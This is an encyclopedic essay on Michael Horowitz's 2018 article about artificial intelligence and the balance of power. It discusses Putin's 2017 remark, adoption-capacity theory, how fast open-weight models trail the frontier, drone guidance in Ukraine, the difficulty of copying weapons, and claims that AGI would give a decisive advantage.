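# Michael Horowitz's 2018 article on artificial intelligence and the balance of power

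## Putin's remark and the article that began with it

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* is an article by the American political scientist Michael C. Horowitz, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in May 2018. It examines how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect the balance of power, meaning the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Horowitz asks whether the armed forces that get AI first will keep an edge over their rivals, or whether the rivals will catch up too quickly for the edge to matter. He works through two scenarios without settling on one answer. In both, much depends on how well armed forces use the technology, regardless of who invented it.

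Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania known for his work on how new ways of fighting spread between countries. From 2022 to 2024 he was the U.S. deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.

The article opens with an already famous remark that Russian president Vladimir Putin had made eight months earlier. People usually quote only part of it.

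### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin gave a televised "open lesson" from Yaroslavl, northeast of Moscow. More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). The 45-minute lesson covered AI, space, medicine and the human brain.

The best-known English version comes from the state-funded Russian broadcaster RT. In RT's *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), Putin calls AI the future of all humankind, mentions its opportunities and unpredictable threats, and then says, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The translation in the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler...'* (2017) is nearly the same, but it uses "the one who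 becomes the leader" where RT has "whoever", and it describes the threats as difficult to predict "now".

The paraphrases around the quotations differ more. RT wrote that whoever masters AI *first* will rule the world, and the Associated Press wrote that whoever reaches a *breakthrough* will dominate it. Neither word appears in the sentence both outlets quote, in which Putin speaks only of the leader. A leader need not have been first, since many companies lead markets that others opened, and much of Horowitz's article is about the difference between leading and being first.

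Both outlets also carried the second half of Putin's remark, which is usually left out when the remark is quoted. Putin said that he did not want anyone to monopolise the field. In the Associated Press translation, he called a "monopolist position" "strongly undesirable"; in a third translation, carried by Gant News, he wanted to keep a monopoly out of any one "pair of hands". He added that if Russia came to lead in AI, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it shares its nuclear technology. That promise is narrower than it sounds, because the nuclear technology Russia shares is civilian, mostly power reactors that it builds and fuels for paying customers of its choosing.

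The Kremlin's English text, as Johnson's Russia List reproduces it, contains only Putin's opening remarks and nothing on AI, so the English wording of the AI passage comes from news translations. In the opening remarks, Putin told the pupils that competition between countries was strong and even fierce, that some countries had far more people than Russia and others much more effective technology, and that Russia needed qualitatively new advances to keep its sovereignty. Given that view of Russia's position, he had an obvious reason to call somebody else's monopoly undesirable.

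The reassuring caveat was quickly "lost in the din", as Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war* put it. Three days after the lesson, Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, was already correcting "more excitable outlets" that had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. As late as July 2026, the technology site TechRadar ran the remark as a quote of the day, in *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*.

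Putin has returned to the theme since, though his claim has varied. In May 2019, according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, he said that anyone able to get a monopoly in AI would rule the world. That is easier to believe than the 2017 version, since a leader may have several close rivals and a monopolist has none. Reports of what he said in November 2026 at AI Journey, a conference in Moscow, conflict. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) has him warning that the countries leading in AI will be masters of the world, and recalling that he said so ten years ago, though it was nine. A day later, Haberler's *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026) had him saying that possession of AI does not guarantee ruling the world. He may well have said both, if he meant that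 having the technology is different from leading in it.

### What Horowitz made of it

Horowitz quotes three sentences of RT's version and cites The Verge's *Putin says the nation that leads in AI 'will be the ruler...'* for them. He leaves out the caveat on monopoly and the promise to share, which The Verge reported in its closing paragraph. The omission matters little for his purpose, because he uses the remark as an example of a growing belief, alongside similar remarks by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who called for a national AI strategy like the one America had for space, and Elon Musk, who warned that unchecked AI could risk a third world war. But the omitted part bears more directly on his question than the part he quotes. Putin's promise assumes that the leader in AI will be able to choose whether to share it, and in one of Horowitz's two scenarios the leader has no such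 choice.

Horowitz argues that AI could have large effects on the balance of power, in one direction or another depending on facts that nobody had in 2018, but he does not predict that it will reshape that balance. Readers sometimes mistake the article's opening for its thesis. When he writes there that statements like Putin's "suggest" a large and perhaps deterministic influence on world politics, he is describing other people's view. His next sentence leaves open whether the consequences will be revolutionary or merely incremental. He writes that "in many ways it is too soon to tell" what role AI will play, and he calls forecasts in this area necessarily tentative.

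Horowitz is more certain that how people use a technology matters at least as much as the technology itself, though the strength of his claim varies. In the introduction, he writes that the impact of a new technology "often depends as much or more" on how people and organisations adopt it. Some pages later, he says decades of research show that it depends "much more" on their choices. The first version is modest and hard to dispute, but the second needs a good deal of evidence, and most of what he offers is historical.

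The article covers less than its title suggests. Horowitz defines AI as the use of computers to simulate human behaviour that requires intelligence. Not every robot uses AI. Boston Dynamics' door-opening SpotMini does not qualify, because a human operator steers it. He also distinguishes three degrees of independence in machines. An *automatic* device, such as a tripwire mine, responds mechanically to one trigger, an *automated* system runs through several pre-programmed steps, and an *autonomous* system pursues a goal within limits that its programmers set.

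Horowitz considers only *narrow* AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), at the far end of his scale, would be able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, though definitions vary. He leaves AGI aside because, he argues, narrow applications were the most likely to affect armed forces over the following two decades, and experts disagreed widely about anything beyond them. In the survey he cites, only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049.

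The two decades Horowitz considers run from 2018 to 2038, so less than half of that period has passed. But he describes narrow systems as having no prospect of doing anything beyond their one task, and today's general-purpose language models, which write software, read images and plan, do not fit that description.

### An enabler, not a weapon

Horowitz sorts technologies by their basic use. A telegraph connects people, a missile damages a target, and a railway moves goods and troops. Other technologies have no single purpose and work inside many others, across most of an economy. Economists call these *general-purpose* technologies, and Horowitz also calls them *enabling* technologies. He puts AI in this group, along with electricity and the internal combustion engine. He is arguing against a habit in American defence circles of talking about AI as though it were a munition. He connects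 this habit with the "Third Offset", a Pentagon initiative to preserve American military superiority through emerging technologies.

Horowitz gives the example of the armed Reaper drone, which a pilot flies from a distant base. He notes that an autonomous version, flown by an algorithm, would look the same from the outside. Analysts can count an enemy's tanks or submarines from satellite photographs, but they have no comparable way to count its AI.

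Horowitz describes three kinds of military use for AI. First, it can direct machines, so that tanks, aircraft or ships operate without human supervision. This includes swarms, which are groups of drones coordinated by algorithms. Second, it can interpret information, as in Project Maven, an American programme to automate the analysis of drone video. The underlying task is to find and label things in images quickly, which software also does with holiday photographs. Third, it can support command and control. Several narrow systems, working in layers, would analyse large amounts of data and make forecasts to guide commanders' decisions or the actions of other algorithms.

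Most of this had not yet happened in 2018. Horowitz judged that efforts to bring AI into armed forces had been limited, and he quoted the engineer Missy Cummings, who described agencies as "struggling to make the leap" from developing autonomous vehicles to operating them.

The comparison with electricity rightly suggests that AI, as a general-purpose technology, will be used in many places, but it doesn't show who will gain from it. The combustion engine was an enabler too, and it made possible the tank and the bomber, which only some countries could build in large numbers or use well. Horowitz turns to a theory he already had to explain who gains.

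### Adoption-capacity theory

The theory concerns *military innovations*, which Horowitz defines as major changes in how a force organises itself and fights, usually but not always with new devices. The tank, for example, was a technological innovation, and Germany made a military innovation by combining it with other arms in the Second World War, an approach now called blitzkrieg. By this standard, Horowitz writes, AI had produced no military innovation by 2018, and its use in war had not yet reached even the stage of the first tanks in the First World War.

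According to *adoption-capacity theory*, how fast an innovation spreads and whom it favours depend on its financial and organisational demands. The financial demands depend on the cost of each unit of hardware and whether the underlying capability has a commercial base or is purely military. The organisational demands depend on whether the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its critical task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

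If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states buy it and move further ahead. If it is affordable but requires upheaval, the strongest militaries may be the worst placed to adopt it, because they have the most invested in the old way and feel the least need for a new one. Horowitz considers this kind of failure a key way the balance of power changes. If an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few states adopt it and it spreads slowly.

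He built the theory in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, from four cases: battleship fleets around 1900, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, and suicide bombing by armed groups. A nuclear arsenal is very expensive but requires comparatively little reorganisation of the forces that hold it. Suicide bombing costs very little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it would have radically changed how they worked.

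To apply the theory to a new technology, Horowitz derives three questions from it.

How AI changes the character of warfare can depend on which sides have it. Machine guns helped the attacker when only one side had them, but they helped produce the stalemate of the trenches when both sides had them, along with barbed wire. Horowitz expects AI, above all, to make fighting faster. He also raises the possibility that large numbers of cheap, networked machines could make small numbers of expensive ones vulnerable, which would reverse a preference for quality over quantity that goes back to the Second World War. In the nearer term, he thinks the best use of AI may be to improve existing ships and aircraft.

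One question is who will be able to use AI. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. Complexity affects whether a military can use AI, and so does trust, because commanders are less likely to rely on a system whose behaviour they can neither predict nor explain.

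Scholars call the spread of a technology from its originator to others *diffusion*. Its speed determines how long a state keeps its *first-mover advantage*, the edge it has from getting a capability before its rivals. If diffusion is quick, *fast followers* erode that edge by copying the advance soon after someone else makes it. Technologies with only military uses, such as stealth aircraft, tend to spread slowly, while railways spread fast because merchants wanted them. AI has features of both. Training an advanced system takes a great deal of computing hardware, which keeps poorer countries out, but the finished product is software, which is easy to copy and needs far less computing power to run. The extreme case today is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

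Horowitz admits that the theory "requires adaptation" for AI, because he developed it for major military innovations and in 2018 AI had not yet led to one. The practical difficulty was that two of the theory's main inputs, the cost of the relevant systems and the amount of reorganisation they would require, were unknown.

Horowitz therefore divides his analysis by the source of the technology, the unknown that most affects his conclusions. If military AI is mainly *dual-use*, relying on technology that companies develop for civilian markets, he expects it to spread quickly and give first movers little lasting advantage. If the most important applications are *militarily exclusive*, relying on research with no close civilian counterpart, rivals would find them harder to copy and first movers would keep more of their lead.

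## The case that military AI spreads quickly

The dual-use scenario in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* starts with automation's effect on jobs. Horowitz cites a McKinsey estimate that automation would disrupt the jobs of about 400 million people by 2030, and an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. He uses these estimates only to show that companies in nearly every industry have a reason to pay for AI. By some accounts, their demand was already slowing military projects in 2018, because good AI engineers were scarce and armed forces could not match the salaries. Armed forces might therefore have to turn to civilian companies, as the Pentagon did when it brought Google into Project Maven.

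Companies also spread AI by selling it abroad, and their profits attract imitators, so Horowitz thought that firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. Some companies gave their tools away, as Google did in 2015 when it opened TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems, to the public. Researchers worried about accidents published their findings to improve safety, which also made their algorithms easier to copy. Horowitz admits in a footnote that this openness had limits and that Google kept many algorithms to itself. But a trained system is still cheap to copy because it is software.

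In this scenario, a government can draw on companies that already have paying customers, which is easier than building its own research programme. Many governments also have a motive to adopt military AI. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, struggle to recruit soldiers and would gladly buy machines instead. Horowitz adds that in extreme cases following can be better than leading, because the follower does not pay for the original research. The leader keeps its advantage only until others catch up, and states compete mostly to avoid falling behind.

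Horowitz infers from this that quantity will become more important again. If all advanced armed forces have systems of about the same quality, none can count on winning with better ones, so each will try to have more. That favours states that can produce large numbers of cheap machines. He says this will happen only if armed forces all come to the same view of what AI is good for. The inference also requires whole weapons, not just their software, to become similar in quality, which he does not discuss. An air force that copies its rival's targeting algorithm does not also get the rival's engines and radars.

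### Railways, stealth aircraft and the space race

Horowitz supports the scenario with historical comparisons, including one between railways and stealth aircraft. Trade paid for dense rail networks around the world, so no country could keep a lasting military advantage in railways. Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, are expensive, complex and purely military, and very few states have managed to build them.

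If anything, the railway comparison understates how fast AI can spread. Countries that copied the railway still had to lay track, but copying a trained model takes only a download and some computers. The stealth comparison is weaker. Horowitz calls stealth an outlier, uniquely hard to copy among the military technologies of the past few hundred years, so almost anything will spread quickly next to it. Armed drones are a more ordinary case. Horowitz used them as his example of a recent, advanced technology that numerous states had developed, according to a summary of his October 2020 talk by its host, the Pentagon research programme SMA (2020).

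Horowitz also doubts the popular comparison between AI and the space race. Two governments ran that race for national rather than commercial purposes, and it had a finish line, though it also produced valuable by-products, including the satellites that led to GPS. Horowitz thinks competition in dual-use AI would look more like the Second Industrial Revolution of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the United States and others competed in steel, chemicals, petroleum and electricity. A country could lead in one industry while trailing in another, and no country could win outright.

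Later events have supported Horowitz less on this point. Companies and armed forces in many countries now use AI, but two countries are the main competitors at the research frontier, as in the space race. The most capable closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service, are American, and the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

### The 2020 essay

In 2018 Horowitz left both of his scenarios open. Two years later, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, he mostly favored diffusion. He wrote that AI's general-purpose character "will limit first-mover advantages in most AI application areas". He had also come to see "dual-use" as too narrow a label for AI. Satellite navigation is dual-use because it has military and civilian purposes, whereas AI, like the steam engine, has uses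 almost everywhere.

Some of Horowitz's reasons for expecting military AI to spread quickly were new. Just knowing that a rival has built an algorithm for a task helps others build their own, because they know it can be done. Universities were training many more AI programmers, the relative cost of computing power was falling, and hackers could steal what a country failed to develop. He also played down China's supposed advantage in data. He argued that records of a billion consumers do little to train software for war, and that the American military's decades of combat experience should be more useful. That last argument is hard to reconcile with the others, because combat records are not for sale and an advantage that comes from them would spread slowly.

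Horowitz expects most military uses of AI to borrow from commercial algorithms, and he thinks countries with substantial armed forces and information economies could copy those uses fairly quickly. More specialised uses, such as software that helps commanders manage a complicated battle, would be rarer but could give the first mover a much larger advantage. He also makes an exception for AGI, which he thinks would change the situation entirely. The claim about "most application areas" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the spread of ordinary systems would matter little if the few specialised ones decided battles.

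### When a technology spreads unevenly

A technology open to everyone can still shift power enormously if some countries adopt it and others don't. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives historical figures in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third, with roughly equal levels of industry per head. By 1900 Europe produced 62 percent, China six percent and India less than two. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

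The gap also opened within Europe. From 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only seven percent in Russia, which did not. Scharre rejects the phrase "AI arms race", partly because AI is not a weapon, but he thinks countries may well be in a race to adopt AI across their economies. He uses the nineteenth century as evidence that countries can lose such a race.

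These figures don't isolate the effect of uptake. Britain ruled India for much of the period, so some of India's decline may be a result of European power rather than a cause of it. A country's share of world output can also fall while its output holds steady, if others grow faster. But even heavily discounted, the figures weaken the argument that the balance of power won't change much because the technology will spread. The comparison with the Second Industrial Revolution raises the same problem. Britain, the early leader, lost its edge as Germany and the United States overtook it in steel before 1900. The dual-use scenario predicts this loss, but the balance of power shifted greatly as a result.

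Horowitz can accept most of this. His claim about first movers concerns how long they stay ahead of states that can follow, and adoption-capacity theory is meant to explain why some states can't. In the 2020 essay he grants that even a quickly copied technology could have lopsided effects, because some militaries are better placed than others to use it. Yet just before that he writes that general-purpose uses, taken "on their own", should do little to make some states stronger than others. The two statements are consistent only if "on their own" sets aside differences in how well militaries can use the technology. Historically, those differences have been normal. Fast diffusion is therefore a reason to doubt that being first will be decisive, but it gives little reason to expect the balance of power to stay the same.

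### How many months behind

In 2018 nobody could measure how fast AI spreads. Several organisations now do so by tracking how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. That lag is roughly how long a state with no AI developers of its own would have to wait for a given level of ability, provided it has the computers to run the model.

The research group Epoch AI reports the shortest lags. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gave an average of about three months in October 2025, and by May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports longer lags. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which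 the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI also used private tests, which developers could not have prepared for, and the model did much worse on those. It scored 44 percent on a private software-engineering test where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, though the two were nearly level on competition mathematics. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, shows the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The longer estimates are the better guide to how well these models would work for a military, because its problems will not be on public tests either.

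A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. CAISI gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and fits these scores to the results by assuming that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On CAISI's published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. When the leading models improve this fast, a model eight months behind can still be much weaker.

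Cyberattack is the field where a general-purpose model comes closest to being a military capability in itself. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. That same month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users.

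Reports that the gap has closed altogether deserve some suspicion. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its ranking in tests of front-end coding, the visible part of websites. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The best models did so about 20 times.

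Even so, the best-supported estimates of the lag run from about four months to less than a year. That is fast by historical standards and fits the dual-use scenario well. It also counts somewhat against the exception Horowitz made for AGI. In 2020 he imagined that a system able to write other algorithms and work in many domains would give its owner a substantial advantage. Today's leading models do both to a considerable degree, but so far their developers have had to keep releasing new ones to stay ahead.

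### Copying by distillation

Part of the speed comes from *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which spares it much of the work of discovery. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), together with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The two chairmen, who were arguing for tougher policy, concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on this, though "much" is hard to quantify.

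Individual cases are harder to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, the copying did not carry over all of the two models' ability. On the private software-engineering test, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42 percent, Opus 4.8 at 61 percent and GPT-5.5 at 78 percent.

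Distillation also works only on models the public can use. A follower can't query a system on a classified network, so it can use distillation to copy dual-use AI but mostly not militarily exclusive AI.

Open weights also depend on a decision to release them. Putin promised in 2017 that Russia would share its AI if it led the field, but those behind the leader have done most of the sharing. Chinese developers publish their best models partly because the state wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", a State Council phrase quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee. That policy may not last, since the committee also reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and CNAS has noted draft Chinese export controls that suggest a similar shift. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but without new releases,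 countries that rely on downloads would fall further behind each month.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The lag between language models is evidence about how software spreads, but the best evidence for weapons comes from Ukraine, where both sides fly large numbers of small attack drones. The pilot of a first-person-view drone wears goggles showing its camera feed and steers it into the target by radio. Jamming often cuts the signal during the final approach, so developers have introduced *terminal guidance*, in which software on the drone recognises the target and steers the rest of the way without a radio signal.

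Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, gave hit rates in an interview that he and Horowitz did with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Ukrainian operators had told Joshi that a highly trained pilot in an elite unit could hit the target up to 70 or 75 percent of the time, and an average pilot perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With AI guidance over the last few hundred metres, and in some cases up to two kilometres, the rate was above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training.

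The first two figures are what operators told a journalist, and the third is his impression from the companies and other groups that build the guided systems, which have an incentive to report their best results. None comes from a controlled trial, and the 80 percent may not count drones lost before the guidance takes over. If the figures are accurate, an average pilot needs five to seven ordinary drones for each hit, but little more than one guided drone. A guided drone could therefore cost four times as much without raising the cost per hit. The software adds little for an elite pilot. It mainly reduces the need for skilled pilots, which matters most to countries with small armies and few reserves, the same countries Horowitz had expected to want such machines.

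Horowitz calls the wider development *precise mass*. Accurate weapons used to be expensive, so forces had few of them. Horowitz says that advances in AI and manufacturing, together with the spread of basic precision guidance, now let practically everyone strike accurately at lower cost. He expects the same in space, on the ground and at sea.

This is close to the return of quantity that he inferred in 2018, but it came about differently. He had expected quantity to matter once rivals' best systems were about equally good, and he had in mind swarms of machines coordinating with one another. In the interview he said one reason swarms have been slow to appear is that an enemy can jam or hack the signals drones send each other. He thinks one person might instead oversee perhaps 50 weapons, each guiding itself over the last two kilometres.

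The guidance is a good example of dual-use AI, since recognising a vehicle in a video image resembles many civilian tasks. Horowitz expects it to spread, and asks his listeners to imagine it on the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. Once both sides have it, the side that can build and launch more drones has the advantage.

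## The case that the first mover keeps its lead

In the second scenario of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the most important military AI is exclusive to the military, and whoever has it first stays ahead for longer. Horowitz's main example is a battle-management algorithm, which would coordinate a military operation at machine speed, perhaps with a human commander supervising. Few civilian tasks resemble running a battle, whereas recognising vehicles in video images is a common one. The nearest civilian equivalent he can suggest is a system that runs a whole factory. With no commercial version to adapt, a rival has to steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or watch it in use and work out the principle behind it.

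Even software with an obvious civilian counterpart needs extra work before armed forces can use it in war. An enemy will try to jam, hack or *spoof* it (feed it false signals). A swarm of drones has to reorganise itself when the enemy shoots some of them down, and work with satellites, early-warning aircraft and crewed aircraft that were not designed to work with it. Horowitz thinks this integration could be hard enough to deter many armed forces from investing heavily.

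Computing hardware is another barrier. If training an advanced system costs more than companies in most countries can afford, AI spreads only through trade, agreements between governments, or hacking. In 2020 Horowitz expected this barrier to shrink because the relative cost of computing power was falling. But the cost of training a system to a fixed level of ability can fall every year while the cost of training the best system rises, because the leaders spend their savings on training larger systems. Cheaper computing therefore helps followers match last year's systems much more than it helps them catch up with the leaders. Open-weight models let followers avoid the training cost entirely, but only for systems that developers have chosen to release.

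Horowitz concludes that this scenario would concentrate military competition among the United States, China and Russia rather than narrow the gap between strong and weak states. He includes Russia because of its armed forces, not its AI companies. The order among the leaders could still change, so a lasting first-mover advantage would not necessarily belong to the United States. A Chinese military that developed battle-management algorithms sooner, or was more willing to use them, might shift power in the Asia-Pacific if the algorithms worked as designed.

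### Why China struggled to copy the F-22

Horowitz supported his claim that integration is difficult by citing a forthcoming article by Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and he extended its argument to AI. That article, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019), disputes the belief that a rising state can copy its rivals' best weapons quickly and cheaply. It quotes Horowitz as one of the scholars who hold this belief; he had written in earlier work that specific technologies are not difficult to copy.

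They attribute the difficulty to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any component may interfere with any other, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Going from 300 components to 300,000 raises the number of pairs from about 45,000 to about 45 billion. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

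An imitator therefore needs laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects, which Gilli and Gilli call *absorptive capacity*. Civilian industry used to supply much of this. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. But modern weapons need a precision that civilian factories rarely have. The Soviet Union learned through the Walker spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Moscow later bought better machines from a Toshiba subsidiary, in breach of Western export controls, so a determined buyer can sometimes get past this barrier.

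Money helps less with acquiring *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain from experience and can't fully write down. The United States lost some of its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads. When it needed more, it found few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

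Gilli and Gilli test the theory on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every existing one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of serious experience building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design and even obstructed research on turbines. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells hit their targets, against 2.3 percent of German ones.

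China had far more help in copying the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about 20 years after work began, but its engines were underpowered and some of its features made it easier to detect. China spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. One of the new engines exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still did not know why.

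Copying did not save much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. They call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but by those figures it is 16 to 30 percent.

The J-20 is good evidence that stolen designs are not enough to catch up, but weaker evidence about weapons in general, because Horowitz regards stealth as an outlier and the case study ends only a year or so after the aircraft entered service. The political scientist Robert Farley also objected that China may be behind the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. The two researchers discussed his objection in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). His description is close to Horowitz's second scenario, in which a few powers pull away from the rest but still compete with each other.

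Their theory also doesn't establish when a simple weapon is enough. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that earlier expectations of drone wars now looked "surreal", because basic countermeasures worked against drones and most countries lacked the communications to use them. He was right about the countermeasures, but small attack drones still became one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. Gady also asked about anti-ship missiles, which cost around a million dollars or less, compared with $13 billion for an American aircraft carrier. Gilli called the objection valid but noted that China was building carriers and fighters too, which suggests that it does not think missiles are enough.

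The argument applies less to trained AI models than to the military systems that use them. Someone who steals a copy of a trained model has the finished product, whereas someone who steals an aircraft blueprint still lacks most of what the builders know. Connecting the model to radars, radios and weapons, and getting the combined system to work under attack, is much more like building a fighter. Gilli and Gilli expect this integration to get harder as systems become more autonomous.

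### The claim that AGI would settle the contest

Some people in and around the AI industry make a much stronger claim about AGI and *superintelligence*, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that "whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage." He accepts that the United States could fall behind in one or two ordinary technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and still preserve the military balance, but he thinks superintelligence is different because so much else would follow from it.

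An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces this way of thinking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". The article, whose author is sceptical, describes two ways a superintelligence might give its owner such a lead. It might find cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's command and control. Or it might improve itself, with each version designing a better one, until no rival could match its owner's science. On some accounts, a system that passed a certain threshold would become superintelligent within weeks or even hours.

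The idea has had political influence. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A congressional commission on China had already called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

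Horowitz excluded AGI from his 2018 analysis, apart from one paragraph. He wrote that being first would matter only if it brought a clear reward that a fast follower could not share, such as locking in economic or military leadership. He thought it unlikely that AGI would arrive in such a clear-cut way, or that any country would be far enough ahead to consolidate its lead before others caught up. In 2020 Horowitz conceded that a general algorithm "would give a first mover a substantial advantage". This is less dismissive than his earlier view but does not contradict it, since a substantial advantage can be temporary.

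Horowitz gave his fullest answer in the 2025 ChinaTalk interview, when asked whether China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI. He said that such an attack would presume that AGI is a finish line with a sudden jump in capability behind it, that second place is worthless because the winner's new capabilities cancel out everyone else's, and that the attacker can see its rival's progress well enough to know what to hit and when. He sees many reasons to doubt each of these assumptions. Even a leader who believed them would have to be almost certain before attacking a country whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike.

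Whether rivals can see each other's progress matters for a surprise attack but has little to do with lock-in. The other two assumptions matter for both.

### A lead without a finish line

Horowitz may well be right that nobody will be able to identify the day AGI arrived. That weakens the lock-in argument less than it seems to, because a lead can grow without an identifiable arrival date. The gap in ability between leader and follower is roughly the leader's rate of progress multiplied by the follower's lag in time, so if progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the gap widens.

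If AI progress speeds up, a rival that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind, so the frontier had been rising by about 58 points a month. At twice that pace, a rival still eight months behind would trail by 920 points. The leader's odds of solving a given task would then be more than 150 times the follower's, instead of about 12 times.

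The lock-in argument therefore holds only if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research and followers do not speed up with it. The evidence from 2026 counts against the second condition, since open-weight models still trail by only about four months to less than a year. But those estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so a developer or government that kept its best system to itself would have a longer lead than they show.

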